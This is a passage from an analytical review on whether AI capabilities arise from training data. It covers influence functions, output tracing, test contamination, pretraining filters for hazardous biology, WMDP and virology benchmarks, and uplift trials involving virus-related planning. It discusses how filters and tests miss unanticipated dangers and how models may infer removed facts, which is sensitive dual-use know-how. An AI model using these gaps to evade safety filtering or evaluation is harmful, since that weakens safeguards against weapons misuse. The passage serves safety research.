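Auditors who search for a particular kind of text have to know what they are looking for. They can instead start from something the model has written and estimate which documents made it more likely. Measuring a document's effect exactly would require removing it, training the model again and comparing the two versions, which is impractical to repeat for millions of documents.

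Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an approximation called an influence function. Instead of removing document *x*, they calculated what would happen if it counted for very slightly more in training:

influence of *x* = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document *x*, and ∇L(x) is how that error changes as each parameter changes. H describes how the error on all the training data curves around the current parameters, which determines how far they would move if *x* counted for more. That movement is −H⁻¹ · ∇L(x). The logarithm of the probability that the model gives its answer is f, and ∇f converts the movement of the parameters into a change in f. An influence of 1 means that the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

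H is far too big to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues estimated it and left out part of the network. Even then, ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked only a sample of 5 million documents. To check the method, they removed the highest-ranked documents from a smaller fine-tuning set and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell much further than when they removed documents at random.

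The researchers put 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 35 billion. For factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For mathematical questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. Some of the missing answers were elsewhere in the sample. The researchers also found documents containing a step of the working for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence.

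The influential documents for mathematics questions tended to show a method. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, its 100 most influential documents always included some that explained how to do so in code or formulas, and documents that helped with one slope question usually helped with others. An auditor who searched for the answers would have found documents with little influence and missed the influential ones, much as a search for known chemical weapons would have missed the toxicity signal in the drug discovery case. But the calculations were very simple, and Ruis and colleagues say that other kinds of reasoning still need testing.

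They also consider the opposite explanation, that the models were recalling answers from rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely, partly because the influential documents were obviously relevant, but they call their results "evidence, and not proof". They did not examine the fine-tuning data.

On this evidence, the data reading is false for the models' mathematics, even where the data did not contain the particular sum. The developer reading is probably false too. Ruis and colleagues do not discuss Cohere's aims, but a company that sells a language model presumably wants it to do arithmetic and checks that it can.

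### Practice for the test

A model's training data can also include practice for the tests that people use to measure it. Developers usually look for leaked questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Comparing meaning matters because, as Ruis and colleagues note, earlier research found that reworded test questions can affect scores even when a search for matching text misses them.

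A model can also practise a type of task without meeting any of the test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and argue in the title of their paper that it "confounds evaluation and emergence". Suppose the chemistry exam is multiple-choice, and the publisher trained its large model a year after its small one, on newer text that included thousands of multiple-choice quizzes. If only the large model passes, its size will seem to be the reason, but practice with the format might fully explain the pass. The publisher could check by giving both models the same practice and then repeating the exam.

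In such a case the data reading is false, because the practice is itself a training signal. Whether the developer reading is true depends on how the practice got into the data. If developers added quizzes to raise a model's exam scores, they targeted the capability, but if they collected a large mixed set of exercises, they may not have known what it included.

For dangerous capabilities, the opposite mistake may matter more, because a model that has not been trained on a test's format could fail the test even if it has the knowledge.

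### Tracing outputs to their sources

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made searching training data much faster. The tool takes a response from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models and finds the stretches that appear word for word in the training data. Searching the largest model's 4.6 trillion tokens takes about four and a half seconds. It is fast because its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, and shows the user up to ten documents for each.

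In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. The tool found one step of its working, calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten, in the data from the last stage of training. The data reading is therefore false for that step. The developer reading is probably false too, since developers choose the data for that stage with particular skills in mind. But the step is standard, so the model could have learned it in many places, and Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the document caused the output.

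Exact matching also misses a lot. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did badly at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens when the variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match. This is a serious gap for audits of a model's hacking skills. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to a model's moral judgments and found little copied text. Only about 1% of it was in the decision itself, and most of the rest was in the reasoning that led to the decision.

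Influence estimates can in principle catch what word matching misses, but they are hard to check. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses them to study how models learn grammar, and checking its estimates by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. Researchers are still working out how to test such methods, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) is about validating one family of them while a model is acquiring a capability.

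All these methods need the training data. Liu and colleagues say their tool would work for any model whose provider has all of its data, so companies that keep their data secret could still trace their own models' outputs. Everyone else has to rely on what the companies tell them. Pichai's remark about Bengali shows that what a company says can be wrong even when it could check all the data.

### What counts as relevant

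Auditors with complete access would still face the question that Rogers asked about French, of what counts as exposure. For PaLM and Bengali, Briakou and colleagues' tables give several possible answers:

| What the auditor counts | Amount in PaLM's data |
|---|---|
| Passages in Bengali alone | 826,933 |
| Passages in both Bengali and English | 64,012 |
| Passages with at least one translated pair | 16,138 |
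| Translated pairs of sentences | 43,046 |
| Translations with the label "Bengali:" | 2 |

PaLM had almost no training in translating Bengali if an auditor counts only labelled examples, but a lot if the auditor counts Bengali text. Neither count is wrong, and there is no agreed rule for choosing between them. There may also be reason to count data in other languages, since the millions of French and German translations may have taught PaLM something about translating in general, which it could then apply to any language it had learned to read.

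There is also no known amount of relevant training data below which it stops affecting what a model can do. When Briakou and colleagues removed the same translations from the training data of two small models, one lost most of its translation score and the other was barely affected. An auditor who reports finding no relevant material should therefore say what they counted as relevant, and whether anyone has tested how a model of that size performs without it.

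## What happens when dangerous material is removed

Briakou and colleagues removed the translations from a sample of training data to see how much a model's skill depended on them. Other researchers have done the same with text that might help someone make a weapon. They filter the data before pretraining, train a model on what is left, and compare it with a model trained on everything. To the extent that the filter works, it makes the data reading of "not trained for" true. The reassuring argument has its best chance of holding here, because the developers have deliberately removed the dangerous material and can check whether the model lacks the capability.

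### A stand-in for hazardous knowledge

Researchers who want to publish such an experiment need a test of dangerous knowledge that is not itself dangerous. Most use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The paper describes a set of 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The whole set cost over $200,000.

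Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest level contains general facts that any model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. The highest contains material such as instructions for making a weapon, which they left out. They drew their questions from the middle level, which covers knowledge that leads up to a hazardous fact, lies close to it, or forms one component of it. They also removed anything sensitive or subject to American export controls.

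According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be safe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. However, WMDP leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, so a low score is reassuring only if a model that knew the omitted facts would also know the related facts that the benchmark tests. That is likely for a model that learned from textbooks and research papers, but less certain for one that came across a single isolated document.

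Models can also score well by guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The paper therefore introduces two stricter versions of the test. The first drops questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The second has 1,076 questions and hides the options. It measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, so the model cannot compare the answers.

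None of these versions tests whether a model can interpret images or use tools, which an attacker might also need it to do.

### Filtering out biology

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit EleutherAI or the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens included extra instructional and specialist text. Their filter had up to three steps:

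1. A language model read 24,453 documents related to the WMDP biology questions and drew up a list of key terms.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms. It approved documents with fewer than two of them, which made up about 92% of the pretraining data.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on examples of hazardous and harmless text, read the remaining documents and decided which to keep.

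The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the word search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the final-stage documents. The weaker version treated the pretraining data the same way but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

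With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazardous biology questions. With the options visible, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but an existing method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining caused a larger drop. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

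The filtered models also resisted later training on biosecurity text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Enough training on the removed material can still restore the lost ability in these and other filtered models. But the slow relearning is evidence that the models lacked the knowledge, because a little training should have been enough to bring out knowledge they had but didn't show.

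O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another language model write a question about each one that experts could be expected to answer from memory but other people would need the abstract to answer. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. So the filter had removed facts but left the ability to understand and use them, and a model that can search the web is not limited to the facts in its training data. The researchers point out that people who can find the right passage could also read it themselves, so the uplift may be small. That seems right for a question that one abstract answers, but it is less clear for a project that requires combining many papers.

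The team tried to reduce the models' knowledge further by training them on false information about biology, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP. They suspect that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, a higher WMDP score does not always mean more knowledge.

The researchers acknowledge that their models were weaker than others of the same size, because they stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original biology questions. They also acknowledge that the study doesn't establish how the same filter would affect a model hundreds of times more capable.

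### Other filters

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic with a wider target, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the team removed those that scored above a threshold. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples.

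Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gets 25%, so the researchers compared the models' margins above that level, which fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. They found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science. But the unfiltered model had so little hazardous knowledge that the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect models that have a lot.

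The same team also found that a classifier's good test results do not guarantee that filtering with it will work. They compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written description of the content to flag, which scored 0.96 on a measure that penalises both missed documents and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so the team used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered model. The team suspects that this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones they had used to choose the classifier.

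Both teams removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. If an article about farming contains one paragraph about disease, a token-level filter can remove that paragraph and keep the rest. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents.

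The largest model in the study had 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous capabilities, so medicine served as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The aim was to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, those tokens were replaced with a blank marker.

With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance. Filtering tokens slightly reduced performance in biology but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

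These results depend on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Removing more text partly made up for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The filtered models became worse at tasks involving viral proteins, while their performance on other proteins hardly changed. But the losses were uneven across virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the lost ability to predict viral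 sequences, and some other families showed almost no loss on a second task, predicting the effects of mutations.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models, as did Maiwald and colleagues. Briakou and colleagues found the reverse for translation, where removing ready-made examples of translation barely affected the larger of their two models. This may be because a model can learn to translate in many ways, including from ordinary text in each language, whereas a particular medical fact may appear in only a few documents. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the data, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems to work better against broad fields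 of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

Filtering has been more effective in larger models so far, but this trend may reverse. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past a filter. The largest model with a reported size in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, while PaLM, a model from 2022, had 540 billion.

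### Facts that no document states

All these filters look for material that is recognisably about the unwanted subject. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no training document stated.

The researchers chose five well-known cities, including Paris, and gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 examples, each giving the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known place. Every known place was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no single example would reveal the city's identity. The researchers also added small errors to the distances so that the model could not just match them to memorised figures.

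Someone with a globe could identify City 50337 by drawing a circle around each known place, with the stated distance as its radius, and finding where the circles cross. The researchers asked the model to name the city without giving it the distances in the prompt or letting it reason step by step. It still named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food, which the training examples had never mentioned. No example stated that City 50337 was Paris, so a filter that deleted sentences stating this would have removed nothing.

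In another experiment, some models trained on the results of tossing a coin that landed heads 70% of the time, and others on the results for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell these coins apart with 90% confidence, so no single example contained the information. The models' answers were often wrong, but the models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to 80%.

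Treutlein and colleagues compare City 50337 to a dangerous fact that developers have removed from the training data. Descriptions of standard laboratory work, which developers would have no reason to remove, might still imply that fact. But the researchers do not claim to have shown this. Their models failed on some harder puzzles and learned from examples made for the experiment, with no irrelevant documents mixed in. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake.

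Those models are now old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team gave to both, which suggests that newer models may do better still. But nobody appears to have shown that a newer model can reconstruct hazardous knowledge from harmless text in this way. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still listed it as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that a filter has approved.

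The filtering experiments provide some evidence on each side. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still trained on most of the original data, but they did not beat chance on the hazardous questions with the options hidden. If models of that size could easily rebuild missing facts from scattered hints, their scores should have been higher. Maiwald and colleagues, however, found that models trained on no viral proteins still improved with size at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. Between the smallest and largest sizes, they made about 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models made. The estimate is rough, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, and predicting mutations is a long way from planning an attack. But the filtered models must have gained this ability from proteins that the filter left in.

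Newer models can also reason in writing before they answer, which Treutlein and colleagues did not allow. This gives a model another way to combine harmless facts into a dangerous conclusion. Rathi and Radford point out that it also gives safeguards more text to check, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason for longer to work it out.

### Filters depend on anticipation

A filter can remove only what it detects, which depends on what its designers thought to look for. O'Brien and colleagues took their key terms from documents collected for WMDP. Anthropic's team wrote descriptions of harmful content. Rathi and Radford had to define medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues used an existing classification of viruses.

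Suppose the publisher hears about the chemistry exam and trains a new model without the forty textbooks. The new model fails the exam. Then a vet gives it an exam on poisons, and it passes, because the catalogue also includes handbooks on gardening and animal care. The filter worked for chemistry, but nobody had thought about poisons. Before the teacher's first experiment, the publisher had no reason to filter anything.

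Tests often miss the same dangers as the filters they evaluate. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from material associated with WMDP and then used WMDP to test whether it worked. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used WMDP questions both to generate documents for comparing classifiers and to test the finished models. This is a sensible way to check whether a filter removes its intended target, but both the filter and the test would miss a danger that isn't in WMDP.

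Filtering therefore lowers P(capability) in the earlier formula for expected harm, but mainly for dangers that somebody has thought of, which developers are already more likely to find by testing. It may hardly change P(capability) for unforeseen dangers, for which P(found) is already low.

Developers don't have to foresee every use of the material they remove, though. Removing most of virology from the training data also removes the basis for some uses that nobody has imagined. Broad filters can also catch related material. In their strictest version, Maiwald and colleagues removed non-viral proteins that closely resembled viral ones, in case a model could learn about viruses from them. But broader filters also remove more harmless text.

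Other methods rely less on a list of topics. Rathi and Radford say that an ideal filter would remove whatever improves a dangerous capability, whether or not it looks relevant, and that their classifier may miss influential text. This matters because, as Ruis and colleagues found for mathematics, the documents that most influenced an answer often did not contain it. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each token contributed to a model's score on hazardous biology questions. When its developers removed the 10% of tokens with the most influence from a training set and retrained the model, its error on those questions rose 21 times as much as when they removed 10% at random. This method could find influential text that no keyword list would identify. But someone still has to choose the questions, so it works only for capabilities that somebody has thought to test.

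*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to deal with material that labellers miss. Its method reserves some of a model's parameters for a hazardous subject and trains them on examples that people or classifiers have labelled. Unlabelled examples on the same subject then mostly affect the reserved parameters too, so developers can delete those parameters and remove some knowledge that nobody had labelled. When some labels were wrong, the method removed more unwanted knowledge than filtering did. Like filtering, it requires developers to name the subject before training.

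A successful filter makes the data reading of "not trained for" roughly true of a capability, but the developer reading is usually false. The developers did not target the capability, but they anticipated it, which is why they filtered out material related to it, and in these experiments they also tested for it. This is nearly the opposite of the chemistry exam case. The unexpected capabilities behind the argument for concern are the hardest to filter out.

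### What filtering can support

When developers anticipate a danger, filtering can give them a much stronger inability argument, including in a formal safety case, than they could make from their intentions alone. O'Brien and colleagues know what they removed, their models did no better than chance on the stricter test, and the models were slow to regain the knowledge. Together, these findings are better evidence that a capability is absent than a low test score alone, though they don't prove it.

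The experiments also show that developers can separate some hazardous knowledge from general competence. A model does not need to know the details of bioweapons to understand a story or answer questions about law. Even when Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping the closely related subject of biology, the model lost little of its ability in biology. These results count against the argument that a generally capable model must also have dangerous knowledge.

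Harmful knowledge will be harder to separate from useful knowledge where the same knowledge has both good and bad uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of cybersecurity, where skills for attacking a computer system are closely intertwined with skills for defending one. A filter that removed every explanation of how software flaws work would also make a model worse at fixing them.

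Removing dangerous material may also make a model worse at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share concepts, and reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject. However, when Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one with medical tokens blanked out refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But their filtered models had difficulty telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may recognise that a question is about an unfamiliar subject but be unable to judge which questions within that subject are safe to answer.

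Some companies say they already filter their data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of a model whose parameters it released publicly. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what developers had published about this filtering and found no precise account of what anyone had removed, how much, or how they had checked the results. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which dangers a company's filter was meant to cover.

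## How dangerous knowledge comes with general competence

Unless developers choose to filter the training data, a model trained on a broad collection of scientific text will learn a good deal that could help someone make a weapon, along with the rest of the science. Biology is a useful case because researchers have measured both models' knowledge of it and what people manage to do with the models' help.

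### The same knowledge for good and bad projects

Suppose a student working on a vaccine finds that her cells have died over the weekend. She needs to know what those cells require, how people normally handle them, and which of a dozen possible faults to check first. Someone growing the same cells for a harmful project would need the same knowledge, and could find it in the same textbooks, published methods and forum posts about failed experiments.

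A model that learns to predict this text well picks up facts, methods and some skill at tracing a fault to its cause. This skill may be the most valuable part, since anyone can download a published method, but the method rarely covers everything that can go wrong. Such knowledge also carries over from one problem to another, as Ruis and colleagues found in mathematics. So the training data can contain plenty that teaches the harmful use, even though nobody put it there for that purpose.

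Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model whose parameters anyone can download, built for coding, reasoning and working as an agent. The company took care to keep high-quality scientific text in the training data. The filters it describes targeted duplicates, personal data and material unsuitable for a workplace, and it plans to add filters for individual harms. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The company did not list virology among the model's purposes. As with the publisher's forty chemistry textbooks, the dangerous knowledge came with the general material, but on a much larger scale.

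Developers may also want a model to be good at biology. OpenAI tests GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for life-science research, on the research tasks it wanted to improve, such as medicinal chemistry. It tests separately for dangerous capabilities, which it calls "related but distinct". Such a company targets biological skill but does not need to target the misuse of that skill. The drug company in the earlier example was in a similar position, because it needed a toxicity score to find safer medicines.

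### Hazardous knowledge and general ability

If hazardous knowledge comes with general competence, models that are better at most things should also do better on tests of hazardous knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing*, as part of a larger study of which safety tests track general ability. They were worried that companies could present ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

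They first combined twelve tests of general ability into a single score. The tests included common sense, logic, mathematics and medical exam questions.

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. This stops a test with widely spread scores from dominating the others.
2. They found the twelve weights that spread the models out as much as possible when used to add up each model's rescaled results. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or bigger weights would always win.) Statisticians call this weighted combination the first principal component.
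3. They gave each model its weighted total:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's rescaled result on one test, and each w is that test's weight. A model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, while the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results of 26 chat models, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest.

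Ren and colleagues then compared the models' rankings on this score and on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if they are reversed. The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity.

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues rescored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model, and a model counts as safer on WMDP if it gets more questions wrong. The more capable models therefore knew more hazardous material, and the biology correlation would have been +87.5% without the reversal. With 26 models, a correlation that strong means that a model's rank in general capability typically differs from its rank in hazardous biology knowledge by about four places. If the two rankings were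 unrelated, the typical difference would be about eleven places.

Part of this agreement may come from overlap between the tests. Two of the twelve, MedQA and MMLU, include questions on medicine and biology, so the capability score partly measures the same knowledge as WMDP's biology questions. But the correlation for cybersecurity is nearly as strong, even though the twelve tests contain very little about hacking. The format may also contribute. WMDP is multiple-choice, as are several of the general tests, and O'Brien and colleagues showed how far a model can get on WMDP just by choosing the longest answer. A model that gets better at spotting such patterns could score higher on both kinds of test without knowing any more biology.

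These models are also old now, and they ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The order is less regular among strong models. Reflection AI compared Beam with twelve other open models. Beam came eighth on a general molecular biology test with 48.5%, almost 11 points behind the leader, Kimi K3. But it came first on the pathogen test, one point ahead of Kimi K3. All thirteen models beat the expert reference score on both tests. General ability therefore seems to be a good guide to whether a model has this sort of knowledge, but it doesn't reliably show which of two strong models has more.

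### A test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, is much harder to answer correctly by guessing than WMDP. Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. A question with six statements has 63 possible answers that select at least one.

According to SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, it contains 322 questions about practical virology laboratory work, with a focus on working out why an experiment has failed. Some questions require interpreting an image. The questions cover methods that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes, but they exclude overtly hazardous material. They also exclude general molecular biology, so a high score requires more than a good basic education in the subject.

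According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), experts taking the test had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They scored 22.2% on average. The best model in the original study outperformed 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

Scores have continued to rise. The table combines figures from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks results on the test, with figures from SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

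| Who took the test | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Experts | 22.2% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview (February 2025) | 28% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, before release (April 2026) | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% |

Both of the 2026 models beat every expert who had taken the test. Open models have reached similar levels. Reflection AI reports that Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2 scored 56.4% on the 107 image-free questions in a revised version of the test, compared with 21.1% for experts. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, which mostly come from the full test.

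The all-or-nothing scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and experts, the same effect that Schaeffer and colleagues described for arithmetic. If every question had six statements and a test-taker judged each one independently, a score of 22% would correspond to getting 78% of the statements right, and a score of 54% to getting 90% right. A 12-point difference in judging statements would become a 32-point difference on the test. The strict scoring is still reasonable, because a researcher with one wrong belief about what killed the cells can waste another week.

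### Why correlation is not enough

None of this shows that general training causes skill at virology. A developer with more money can train a larger model on more text, which will usually include more virology papers. The developer might also buy specialist scientific data, or train the model on laboratory problems to sell it to drug companies. In all these cases, general scores and virology scores would rise together, even if learning mathematics and history didn't make a model better at virology.

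Ren and colleagues also found that WMDP scores followed the computing power used in training, with a correlation of −91.1% for biology. This correlation has the same ambiguity. Where developers had not published a figure, the team estimated computing power as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model could rank high on computing power because it was large or because it had seen more text.

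A causal test would have to change one ingredient at a time. Researchers could train four models of the same size on the same number of tokens:

- one on ordinary text with almost no science,
- one on ordinary text plus a large amount of general science,
- one on ordinary text plus specialist virology,
- one on ordinary text plus both.

If training on general science raised the virology score without the specialist papers, it would be teaching some of the skill. If only the models trained on specialist papers improved, the correlation across commercial models would probably arise because large training collections contain such papers. The model trained on both would show whether general science helps a model learn more from the specialist papers.

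The researchers would need to repeat all this from several random starting points and give every model the same practice with the test's format. They would also need several sizes of model, since size made a large difference in Briakou and colleagues' translation experiments. The difficulty is cost, because models small enough to train many times would probably score close to zero on VCT, and few organisations could afford to train several versions of a model that does well on it.

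The filtering experiments cover part of this design. In small models, at least, general competence was not enough to provide the particular facts that the filters removed, though O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use such facts when the prompt supplied them. Models plausibly get many of the facts from specialist text and much of the ability to apply them from general training.

Slight evidence suggests that developers can also weaken the connection between general competence and dangerous knowledge in a leading model. The commentator Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, writes that this model matches Anthropic's other top models on many evaluations but is held back in cyber offence and biological threats, "in part by avoiding relevant training". This is Zvi's interpretation of a system card, and it doesn't separate the effect of avoiding that training from the effect of anything else Anthropic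 did.

The argument for concern doesn't depend on whether a model's knowledge of virology comes from specialist papers or is worked out from general science. A developer who trains on a broad collection gets both kinds of material together, and can end up with a model that knows virology without having wanted the virology papers. The source of the knowledge matters more when choosing a remedy. If most of the knowledge comes from the specialist papers, removing them should help a great deal, but if a strong model can work out the same things from general science, filters will have less effect as models improve.

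### From answering questions to making plans

A model's test score doesn't measure what a person could do with the model's help. The vaccine student may get a correct answer about her dead cells and still not know what to do next. To plan a project, she has to put many steps in a workable order, choose materials for each, and notice when something is missing. Then she has to carry out the plan herself and keep the cells alive.

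Zhang and colleagues tested how much models help people with little biological experience answer questions. Ten people from backgrounds such as English and philosophy took VCT and other written tests, alternating between tasks where they could use several leading models of 2025 and tasks where they had only the internet. They scored 5.1% on VCT without models and 27.7% with them, slightly above the experts' 22.2%. On the pathogen test, their score rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The group was small and participants knew which condition they were in, but the differences are large.

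On most of the tests, the best model also did better alone than novices did with help from models. On the general molecular biology test, novices with models averaged 25.3%, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. A benchmark score can therefore overstate what an inexperienced user will get out of a model, even when the task is only to answer a question.

Results are less consistent for longer tasks. In a second group, 47 people with technical backgrounds and some programming experience worked on design problems at a computer. On one, which involved designing pieces of DNA, the average score was 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. On another, a long virology design problem, people with and without models did about equally well. The researchers had given everyone the published paper behind the problem, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage, because models would otherwise have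 helped people find the paper. A mistake in the instructions also makes that result harder to interpret.

Reflection AI ran a planning trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Each had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. Nobody carried out the plans. A specialist graded them against 14 requirements, with extra credit for getting further through the sequence. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total points.

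The trial doesn't support the company's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. It had no group working without a model, so it could measure only the difference between the two models, not uplift. With 20 people, it was also too small to estimate how often someone like the one high scorer would appear. It does show that a model can do very well on virology questions while most novices who rely on it fail to produce a usable plan. Beam was among the best of the thirteen models on both the virology test and the pathogen test.

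Experts seem to get more help with planning. When SecureBio's scientists gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, the model proposed experiments that largely matched those in a study not yet published. Their colleagues judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful uplift on tasks with both good and harmful uses, though SecureBio adds that human input was still necessary because the model's judgement was limited. These are the impressions of a few specialists, with no comparison group, but they suggest that a good plan depends partly on the user knowing what to ask for and what to reject.

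### At the bench

The best evidence about practical success comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological subjects. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

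For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks in a laboratory for four hours a day, without human guidance. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless virus. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

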